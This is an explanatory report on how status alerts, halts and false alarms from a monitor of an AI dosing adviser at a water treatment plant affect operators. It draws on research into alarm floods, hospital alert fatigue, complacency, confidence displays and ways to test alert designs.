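When a halt alarm sounds, a water plant operator may be halfway through comparing pump pressures on another screen. The sound draws attention away from the pumps, an effect psychologists call attention capture. The operator reads the halt message, decides whether to believe it, and orders a jar test. Then the operator returns to the pumps and has to work out which ones still need checking. A false alert causes the same interruption with no benefit.

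Nearly all the evidence on these steps comes from alerts about roads, chemical plants and patients. Some of the hospital alerts come from an AI model, but they warn about the patient's condition, not about whether the model is fit to use.

### What an alert costs the other task

Dual-task experiments give people two jobs at once and measure how an aid that monitors one affects performance on the other. People steered better with an aid that seldom missed a conflict in experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, and worse when false alarms were frequent in experiments by Dixon and colleagues.

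Steering error doesn't show how long a person needs to resume an interrupted job, which probably depends on the job. An operator who was watching a single number loses little, but one who was halfway through adjusting a sequence of valves may skip or repeat a step.

A sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, but a change of color works only if it is in view. That may explain why Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did better with speech than with a colored border, at least when false alerts were fewer. Designers of hospital software face a similar choice between two kinds of visual signal. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* contrasts pop-up windows, which block the screen until the user responds, with scores on a dashboard. Pop-ups can prompt immediate action but interrupt the user, while dashboard scores are easier to overlook.

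A visual signal can also show operators where to look, which is a risk if it points to the wrong place. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) describes earlier work in which marking the location of a road hazard sped up responses even when only half the markers were right, but wrong markers drastically reduced accuracy. A status message that identifies the wrong sensor as the problem could likewise misdirect the operator.

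### Mistimed beeps and false beeps

Song and Wolfe's own experiments used sound alone. In the first, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds, each containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In one block, most clips included three short beeps, which sounded half a second before the hazard began, a quarter of a second before, at the same moment, or a tenth of a second after.

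Drivers responded to hazards faster with beeps than without them, whenever the beeps came. When the beeps came half a second before the hazard, the average response came 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and hazard began together. Song and Wolfe put the gain from an early beep at about 400 milliseconds. A car at 100 kilometers an hour travels 11 meters in that time. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent throughout, though it was about 3 percent lower with the earliest beeps than with none.

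The second experiment added clips without a hazard, so a beep could be false. These made up half of the clips, and 48 new drivers first had to decide whether each clip contained a hazard. The beeps matched the clip 80 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without.

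Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate mistimed and missing warnings much better than false ones. That is plausible, but false alarms were not the only difference between the two experiments. In the first, drivers knew a hazard was coming and the beep showed when to expect it. In the second, the task was different and hazards were half as common, and Song and Wolfe acknowledge that this lower frequency may also have affected the results.

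They also suggest that people may react to the number of false alarms in a session as well as to the rate. Their drivers heard at least 20, while the simulator studies in which people kept complying had eight or fewer. If the number matters, a monitor that gives one false warning every two days reaches 20 in about six weeks, but the experiment can't show whether tolerance recovers overnight.

These drivers had nothing else to do and located hazards with 93 percent accuracy, so the beeps could improve little. Song and Wolfe expect that distracted people might benefit more, and an operator with several screens is more like a distracted driver. They also cite evidence that drivers tolerate a needless warning better when they can see a reason for it. An alert such as "Turbidity reading 75 seconds old" gives the operator a reason, even if the dose turns out to be sound.

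### Alarm floods

IChemE defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At ten in ten minutes, the operator has one minute to notice, read, check and act on each alarm. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators may be able to manage that rate for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

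The best-known benchmarks come from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, whose guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ABB, which makes control systems, cites two figures from the guide: fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another supplier, lists looser typical targets and the levels at which a plant should act:

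| Measure, per operator | Target | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | 432 |
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% (14 minutes a day) | 5% (72 minutes a day) |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% to about 5% | 20% |

Such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them, according to *Chemical Engineering*. They are hard to meet. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005), about a third of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals had less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter had one or two. The remaining consoles, about four in ten, were above the manageable level, although these figures are two decades old.

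The benchmarks count alarms whether or not they are correct, so a console could meet every target in the table with nothing but false alarms. They also cover every alarm the operator hears, so the AI monitor's warnings count toward the same allowance as alarms from pumps, tanks and chlorine sensors. The water plant's monitor gives one false warning every two days, which uses a tiny part of that allowance.

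Operators can stop responding to alerts about faulty detectors when there are too many of them. In 2009 a subway train in Washington, DC, hit a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. The control system raised about 8,000 alerts about faulty circuits a week, or about eight every ten minutes. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitized the dispatchers. This loss of responsiveness is called alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue.

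An AI monitor is likely to alert when operators are already dealing with process alarms, because the upset that triggers those alarms can also push the AI's inputs out of range. During an alarm flood, the plant could keep intermediate warnings about the AI silent but still sound the alarm for a halt, since a halt removes a tool the operator may be using at that moment.

### An AI adviser during an alarm overflow

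An AI adviser could help during an alarm flood by naming the cause. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 47 students in a simulated formaldehyde plant in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Everyone had the recovery procedures on screen. About half also had a box in which an AI named the likely cause of a fault, shortened the procedure to the steps that applied and suggested an exact control setting. A button in the box blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

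In the last of three scenarios, a cooling fault that nobody could fix from the control room set off an overflow of alarms. Participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator made the repair. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which appears to analyze the same experiment, therefore measures survival time in this scenario and assumes that the repair is complete by the 18th minute.

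Students with the AI reacted sooner, recovered faster, had fewer alarms and opened fewer of the detailed plant screens. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the AI's suggestions more than at the procedures. But the plant recovered about equally well in both groups. Outcome counts suggest that in the overflow, students with the AI had trouble recovering the plant and following the suggested settings precisely.

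Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves on two other results. In their group comparison, students without AI performed better overall, but their discussion says students with AI did. The comparison also shows lower situational awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) with the AI, but their conclusion says it was higher. They averaged each student's results across the three scenarios, so the time savings may come mostly from the two easier ones.

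This earlier result comes from students who knew little about control rooms, using an AI built for one simulated plant. The shift in gaze still matters for halts, because an operator who has watched the suggestion box and opened few plant screens will know less about the plant when the box goes blank.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, hospital software shows an alert and records whether the doctor changes the order or overrides the alert. In the unreviewed preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) calculate an average override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

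That figure alone does not prove fatigue. If one alert in five deserved action, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 80 percent of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined clinical outcomes.

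Clinical AI also produces many false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the first version. If staff had responded to every score above the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 scores for each one that came within four hours of a real case.

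Staff often don't respond to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It also reports that the model had partly learned to detect that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A correct alert can waste a doctor's attention if the doctor has already ordered the blood test.

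### Too many alerts, or too many wrong ones

Two of the hospital systems tested by Wong and colleagues show why alert volume and accuracy need to be considered separately. Their published rates imply that the model flagged about 15 percent of visits at Oregon Health & Science University and 5 percent at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Oregon's staff had three times as many flags per visit to deal with, but about 26 percent of those flags were correct, compared with 20 percent in Cleveland.

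A designer can tell the causes apart by comparing how people respond to correct alerts on busy and quiet shifts. If they respond less on busy shifts while the share of correct alerts stays the same, volume is the likelier cause. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes weak evidence of this kind from UK hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busy wards may differ in other ways.

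The remedy depends on what the alert log shows:

| In the log | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that call for no action, or reach the wrong person | Remove or redirect them | Losing an alert that somebody did use |
| Many correct alerts with one cause | Group them | An unrelated fault hides in the group |
| Wrong alerts that clear within seconds | Add a delay | Real alerts come later |
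| Wrong alerts from readings just past the limit | Raise the threshold | More misses |

Removing low-level alerts can sharply reduce alert volume while losing few interceptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted alerts into three levels. Its system intercepted 97 percent of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54 percent of those that triggered warnings, and 1 percent of those that triggered reminders. The 52,146 reminders made up 42 percent of all alerts but only 1.3 percent of interceptions. Dropping them would have prevented few interceptions, although some probably pointed to real problems that doctors ignored.

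Some alerts need a new trigger or recipient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a hospital patient's medication list. The prompt also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the record. Another alert, for patients at risk of suicide, appeared after the nurse had completed the suicide assessment and offered no action to take.

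Removing some alerts doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. One combination of two blood thinners caused 49.8 percent of the alerts. Even if prescribers had overridden all of those, they would still have overridden 76 percent of the rest. Part of the problem was that the software checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements, faults that call for a better rule.

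Grouping alerts helps when they are correct. Suppose a network switch at the water plant fails and twelve sensor readings pass the 60-second age limit almost at once. All twelve alerts are correct, so raising the limit would only delay them. One message, "Network fault: 12 readings out of date", gives the operator the cause and a single thing to do.

Silencing repeated alerts reduces their volume but can also hide useful ones. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals use some form of silencing, and they simulated a rule that suppresses further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when researchers modeled muting at another health system, the model's score for ranking patients by risk fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false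 alerts, which silenced the later, useful ones. That system used the model without local tuning. A safer rule at the water plant would silence repeats of a warning only while the state stays the same, so that a move from warning to critical always sounds.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts, but it doesn't fix a weak detector. The sepsis model already missed 40 percent of cases at the threshold Wong and colleagues used, and it would miss more at a higher one. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases also varied by site, from 14 to 37 out of 100.

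### Complacency

When a monitor is nearly always right and seldom alerts, operators can become complacent. They check it less often than they should, so they miss its failures or respond late. In one older experiment reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), people detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but even then they detected fewer than people doing the task by hand.

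Complacency seems to depend on having other work. In another experiment in the review, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant, but people with only the monitoring task did equally well whatever its reliability. Eye-tracking studies are consistent with this, since people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Two teams moved that part to the center of the screen, but this did not solve the problem. Making a status light bigger and placing it better may therefore not be enough.

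These experiments tested automation that performed a task, and none tested a light that shows whether an AI is within its limits. Such a light could well make things worse, because it gives a busy operator a reason to skip the AI's forecasts altogether. The operator would then miss a rising error that is still below the warning threshold, or a fault that no criterion covers.

Making the automation less reliable would be a poor way to raise operators' detection rate. Suppose an AI recommends ten unsound doses a year and operators catch four. If it recommended 100 and they caught 70, their detection rate would rise from 40% to 70%, but 30 unsound doses would get through instead of six.

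Skipping checks is often sensible, too. With the error distributions used earlier, if 0.1 percent of doses are unsound in dry weather, only about one green-lit dose in 6,000 is unsound. An unsound dose costs 500 times as much as a jar test, so testing every green-lit dose would cost far more than it saved. In a storm, when 5 percent of doses are unsound, about one green-lit dose in 120 is unsound, and a test is worth its cost. The light looks the same in both cases, so the plant could schedule jar tests more often when heavy rain begins upstream and show the time of the next test beside the green light.

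## How do status signals change reliance on the AI?

A long run of green lights can make operators complacent, while a run of needless warnings may lead them to ignore the warnings, ignore the recommended doses, or check everything by hand. Each response needs a different remedy, so designers have to know which one to expect.

Most evidence on false alerts comes from studies of alarms about gauges and products. Experiments on confidence displays and withheld answers are more relevant to status indicators because they use AI advisers, but most of their participants were students or online volunteers working on small tasks.

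### Two kinds of error, two kinds of response

Meyer argued that false alerts mainly reduce alert compliance and that misses mainly reduce alert reliance. According to Drnec and colleagues, operators who repeatedly find nothing wrong after an alert start to verify each one before acting, which takes time and attention, while operators who discover problems the monitor missed start checking more often when it is silent. If the two effects were separate, a designer who set a low alert threshold would lose some compliance but could still count on operators to do other work when the monitor was silent.

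The gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues supports only half of this, because the aid with frequent false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, even though it never missed a failure. Drnec and colleagues report from Meyer's later work that the predictive value of alerts also affects reliance, but only below about 75 percent, where people spend too much time monitoring the automation. A monitor for rare faults will nearly always be in that range.

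Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, suggest that the spillover happens because false alerts are easy to notice, which can lower trust in the aid as a whole. At the water plant, where operators see the false warnings but not the misses, that could lead to needless checks under a green light in dry weather.

### Does the cry-wolf effect work through trust?

The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms, takes its name from a book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms. Researchers disagree about its cause. Many think that false alarms lower trust, and that people ignore alarms they distrust. Others think that people estimate how often the alarm is right and turn to other tasks if it seldom is. The cause matters because training might restore trust, but if people are responding to the alarm's record,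 the alarm has to be right more often.

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey tested the two explanations against each other. In the Berlin control-room simulation, 56 participants responded to alarms they could not check. All five groups had the same detector, which caught 80 percent of faulty containers and falsely flagged 40 percent of sound ones. The groups differed only in the base rate of faulty containers, which ranged from 5 to 80 percent, so the alarms were right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. After a practice round, participants estimated how often the alarms had been right and rated their trust in them.

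Participants' responses correlated much more strongly with their estimates (0.65) than with their trust (0.35), and a further analysis found no sign that the estimates affected responses through trust. Participants trusted the alarm least when it was right half the time, and somewhat more when it was right 10 percent of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey think the trust ratings mainly measured how predictable the alarm was, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict.

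This is good evidence against trust as the main cause, but weaker evidence that people respond rationally. As in the later Berlin experiments, the penalties made it best to answer alarms only if they were right more than half the time. The groups whose alarms were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did answer over 90 percent of them. Groups with less reliable alarms answered them roughly as often as the alarms were right, a habit called probability matching. If alarms are right 30 percent of the time, answering a random 30 percent of them produces 42 wrong decisions per 100 alarms, while ignoring them all produces 30.

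Probability matching would be much more harmful at the water plant. With an error limit of 7.5 percent, about one alert in 47 is correct, so an operator who matched that rate would order a jar test for only that share of alerts. But a miss costs 500 times as much as a test, so every alert is worth a test. The operator therefore has to weigh the costs as well as estimate the predictive value correctly, and the experiment kept the costs equal throughout.

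The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and the experiment measured trust with a single rating. Wiczorek and Manzey also suggest that trust may matter more where people can compare an alarm with other data and learn how the system generates it, and they cite studies that found a close link between trust and responses. But a later analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Pharmer and colleagues summarize, pooled many experiments and found that people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. Changes in the automation's reliability changed trust more than twice as much as they changed behavior. A plant that surveys its operators about the monitor could see trust fall sharply while their actions hardly change, so the alert log is a better guide to reliance.

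### Self-confidence and feedback

Another theory predicts that people follow an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise follow their own judgment. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, tested this with 80 students. The students judged from pictures whether products were faulty, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass". The aid was right 90 percent of the time for half of the students and 70 percent of the time for the rest. In each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

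Here compliance is how much a red cue lowered the evidence a student needed to reject a product, and reliance is how much a green cue raised it. Both are in standard deviations, relative to the same student working alone. The last column converts the students' sensitivity into an approximate share of correct decisions, assuming their errors were evenly spread.

| Aid | Feedback | Compliance with red | Reliance on green | Decisions correct |
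|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 89% |
| Right 90% of the time | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Right 70% of the time | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 79% |
| Right 70% of the time | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 79% |

Students working alone were right about 82 percent of the time. Without feedback, the good aid did not significantly improve their accuracy, although copying its answers would have made them right 90 percent of the time. The weak aid lowered their accuracy because they followed it to some extent even though their own judgment was better. Feedback helped students use the good aid better but did not stop them from using the weak one. Each aid made as many misses as false alarms, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two errors.

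Students' confidence in their own judgment predicted neither compliance nor reliance. Their trust in the aid after training predicted reliance on green cues (a correlation of 0.31) but not compliance with red ones. Aid quality could explain part of that correlation, because it covers all 80 students, and those with the better aid both trusted it more and relied on it more. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students treated the aid as a teammate and felt that they should contribute something themselves and also make some use of its advice, whatever its quality. The experiment did not test that explanation.

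A person's confidence in a particular answer may still matter. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they had been least sure of their own, and 36 percent when they had been most sure. An operator who is generally confident may therefore still copy the AI's dose on a day when the river looks strange, which is when the AI is most likely to be wrong.

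### Telling people more about the aid

Pharmer and colleagues tested two ways of making an aid more transparent, and only one seemed to help. Students steered a simulated ship away from another vessel while an aid recommended turning left or right. Under the rules of the road, navigators should turn right and pass behind. In an earlier experiment, the aid ignored those rules, and students followed its left-turn advice 48 percent of the time. In the new experiment, the aid took the rules into account and the instructions explained this. The 72 students followed its left-turn advice 61 percent of the time.

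The comparison is between two separate experiments, and the aid's algorithm changed along with the explanation, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that a monitor's operators might be more willing to act on an alert that conflicts with their own rule of thumb if they know the designers took that rule into account.

In a second experiment, 56 students used a similar aid, and half of them also saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. They followed 75 percent of its turn recommendations, compared with 72 percent for students without the score, which is no detectable difference. The scores were not much of a guide:

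| Difficulty of the trial | Confidence shown | Recommendations correct | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 points, but its stated confidence varied by at most 15. Students in both groups followed the aid less on harder trials, so they apparently noticed the difficulty, or the aid's errors, without a confidence score. A wider and more accurate range of scores might have worked better.

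Other studies of AI confidence disagree. *Engaging with AI* found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer care, low displayed confidence reduced clinicians' trust and agreement and made them take longer, and their performance fell slightly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted without improving their decisions. In one of them, people did poorly on the same cases as the AI, so when a low score led them to reject its answer, their own answer was just as weak.

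An intermediate warning has the same limit. If the water plant had no laboratory and the operator had only a guess to fall back on, the warning might change the dose without improving it.

### What do people take a green light to mean?

An operator could easily think the plant's green light means that the dose is right, when it means only that no criterion has failed. This misreading is more likely because many green lights do give a verdict, like the "Pass" in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. Nobody seems to have directly tested how operators interpret a "within criteria" light beside AI advice, even in the recent work on confidence displays.

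The closest evidence concerns AI systems that display too much confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 percent of participants with an overconfident AI noticed that its stated confidence was too high. Participants in this group followed the AI's advice 70 percent of the time and had a misuse rate of 41 percent, compared with 57 percent and 28 percent for participants with a well-calibrated AI. A green light would work like an overconfident score if an operator took it to mean that the advice was correct, though its designers did not intend that meaning.

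Where errors are frequent, users may learn from experience that an accepted output can still be wrong. In the study by Dario and colleagues, the runway model was wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that the monitors accepted, so anyone who took acceptance as proof would soon learn otherwise if the errors were visible. At the water plant, nearly every green-lit dose in dry weather is sound. Operators there could believe for a whole career that green means correct, and the belief would rarely cause trouble until the first bad storm.

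Wolczynski and colleagues partly tested a related worry, that advice which gets past a filter looks better than it is. They told one group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and then withheld some of its advice. This did not raise confidence in the remaining advice detectably more among participants who considered themselves financially expert than among the others. Because the test compared these two kinds of participants, it would have missed an increase that both shared.

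Adding a standing caution to the light, such as "The AI may still be wrong", may not improve operators' decisions. The review in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept answers without making them more accurate. The caution would also appear beside both sound and unsound doses, so it wouldn't help the operator tell them apart. A label that names what the monitor checked, such as "Sensors current, inputs in range, forecasts accurate up to 08:35", gives the operator more to reason with. In heavy rain, for example, an old time on the label would be a reason to order a jar test. Whether operators would use the label that way is untested.

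### What happens on the cases the AI leaves to people

Designers usually assume that when a system halts, the operator will do as well as someone who never had the AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photos from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI judged whether most of the photos contained an animal and deferred to people on the ones where it was least reliable.

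Each of 198 online participants judged 80 deferred photos, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Some photos came with a message that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, some with both and some with neither. Accuracy was as follows (the figures in the right-hand column follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report):

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
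|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

In status-display terms, the bottom row compares a halt with a critical mark beside a visible output. People did about three points better with the halt, and the mark with the output was hardly better than showing them nothing. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people concentrate harder by suggesting the photo was difficult, but they did not measure how long people looked. Even with the best message, people got nearly four in ten deferred photos wrong.

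The predictions hurt accuracy because, without a deferral message, a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by only 5.1. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photos it got right, so predictions had less room to help them than to mislead them. People also followed predictions more when they were unsure. On these figures, showing the prediction improves accuracy on average if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 37 percent of the cases in question (5.1 / (5.1 + 8.7)). When the water plant's indicator is in its critical state, the AI's dose is wrong 27 percent of the time in dry weather and 95 percent in storms, so under the same rule the plant would show the dose in dry weather and hide it in storms. The 37 percent threshold comes from wildlife photos, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every task.

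Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found an even larger imbalance. Their 108 participants decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from a simulated AI. On ten ambiguous phrases, participants who saw correct suggestions chose the right label 76 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those who saw wrong suggestions and 69 percent for those who saw none. At those rates, suggestions would have to be right about 80 percent of the time to improve accuracy overall. More than half of the people who saw wrong suggestions said they had not been influenced, so asking operators whether a wrong dose suggestion swayed them will not reveal much.

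Hiding the output did not help as much in the clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The AI there scored three possible causes of a patient's breathing failure, and the system could hide one score while showing the others. The table covers the cases in which a score was wrong, or in which the system withheld it:

| | Clinician alone | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
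| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the scores still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions. Both explanations depend on only some of the scores being hidden, which may be why the wildlife experiment found no such harm. People there had a single question to answer, and nothing else on the screen suggested the answer. Operators at a water plant whose AI recommends both a coagulant dose and a pH setting would be in the clinicians' position if the monitor hid only the dose.

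Experience with clinical decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one and by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. Clinicians also rated cases with withheld scores as slightly harder than cases they handled alone (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale).

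Designers could also replace a doubtful answer with a shortlist. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and, in one condition, showed them the AI's two best answers. When the AI's first choice was right, this raised accuracy by 17.4 points over the baseline. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, so the average gain was about 10 points. The paper treats the difference between the two gains as overreliance, but the shortlist did not appear to make people less accurate when the AI was wrong. A second candidate may help by reminding people that the first is in doubt.

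### Using the advice after it returns

A halt could make operators less willing to use the AI later, even when it is working again. The ratings collected by Papenmeier and colleagues are only weak evidence against this. Participants found an AI that sometimes gave no suggestion as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a correct suggestion, but they gave equally good ratings to an AI that was wrong on a third of all phrases. Because they did not distinguish the accurate AI from the inaccurate one, they had little basis for rating an AI lower when it sometimes gave no suggestion.

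Wolczynski and colleagues measured behavior instead. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, choosing an answer before seeing any advice. For one group, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the decisions between the third and the sixth. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option:

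| | AI always advised | AI had withheld advice twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Acceptance averaged about 64 percent in both groups, which would have hidden the difference between people who considered themselves more expert and those who considered themselves less expert. That difference was statistically significant, although the drop in acceptance among the less expert was not. The difference depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how well they answered.

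When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts who always got advice became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on, from 57 to 41 percent, while those who had gone without it twice stayed between 61 and 67 percent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own view. Experts in the group with withheld advice did report less effort, but in the team's analysis this explains only about 2.3 points of the 15-point effect, leaving most of it unexplained. Participants also reported their effort after the decisions were over.

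These results are weak evidence about halts that follow a real failure, because the AI in the experiment gave only good advice and withheld it at random, and participants never learned whether anyone had been right. At the water plant, the operator has seen a jar test contradict the AI and has good reason to doubt its doses when they return. According to the work reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the accuracy people observe affects whether they accept an AI's answers more than its stated confidence does. The plant could therefore show the latest jar-test results, including the bad ones, next to the restored doses. This kind of feedback helped students use a good aid in the experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, and it would also let the operator see if the AI has not recovered.

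## How can an alert design be tested, and what do laws require?

Many of the numbers behind the water plant's alert design are guesses, including how often doses are unsound and how often an operator working alone gets the dose wrong. The plant can replace these guesses with measurements in four steps:

| Step | Main measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past data through the monitor | Predictive value, availability cost | How operators respond |
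| Run the monitor silently beside live work | The same, with real delays and faults | How operators respond |
| Plant breaches in a simulator | Joint accuracy of operator and AI, time to notice a halt | Behavior after months of routine |
| Watch the logs in service | Override rate | Misses that nobody checked for |

### Replaying past data

A replay feeds a year of recorded readings and forecasts through the monitor and counts the alerts. With the error distributions and dry-weather base rate used earlier, a year of independent hourly checks would contain about nine unsound doses and produce roughly these counts:

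| Error limit | False alerts in a year | Unsound doses caught | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 370 | 8 | 2% |
| 8% | 200 | 7 | 4% |
| 10% | 12 | 4 or 5 | 27% |

The replay should also apply the rule for ending a halt. The plant resumes only after two successive hourly readings below 6 percent, so a false halt would last about 2.6 hours on average unless a jar test cleared it sooner. The share of cases in which the monitor withholds a correct dose is therefore more than twice what it would be if each of the 12 false halts lasted one hour.

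Staff mostly order jar tests when the water looks wrong, so the records will contain few tests from days when it looks normal and will miss unsound doses then. Nine unsound doses are also too few for tuning a limit. Designers who choose a limit using one year's records should count the alerts it produces on records from another year.

Engineers can add invented faults to the recording, such as a frozen sensor or a clock that runs two minutes slow. Software can test the monitor against thousands of these overnight, but only against faults that somebody thought of, and nobody at the plant would have listed organic matter before the storm.

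### Running the monitor silently

In a silent run, the monitor checks live data but shows its alerts only to the engineers. This can expose problems that don't appear in a replay of archived data. For example, if the plant's archive stores a late reading under the time the sensor took it, the replay will have no gap where a live monitor would have halted the advice.

The laboratory should run a jar test after each silent alert and at randomly chosen hours, without the technician knowing which is which. If a test shows that a dose is unsound, the engineers have to tell the operator at once, even though doing so spoils the trial.

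Silent runs produce evidence slowly. If a year-long run produces 16 halts and four prove correct, the true predictive value could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percent. The run should last through at least one storm season.

Plants and hospitals can monitor an AI product they buy without access to its internals. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a monitor for AI that detects brain bleeds on scans. The monitor looks for disagreement between the AI's answer and those of five independent smaller models. According to the brief, most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring, and hospitals mostly rely on reviewing small, hand-labeled samples afterward. All six models can still agree on a wrong answer, since a bad scan can mislead them all.

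### Testing operators with planted breaches

Replays and silent runs test only the monitor. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes studies in which the people who oversee an AI watch it for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. It is a position paper and reports no such study.

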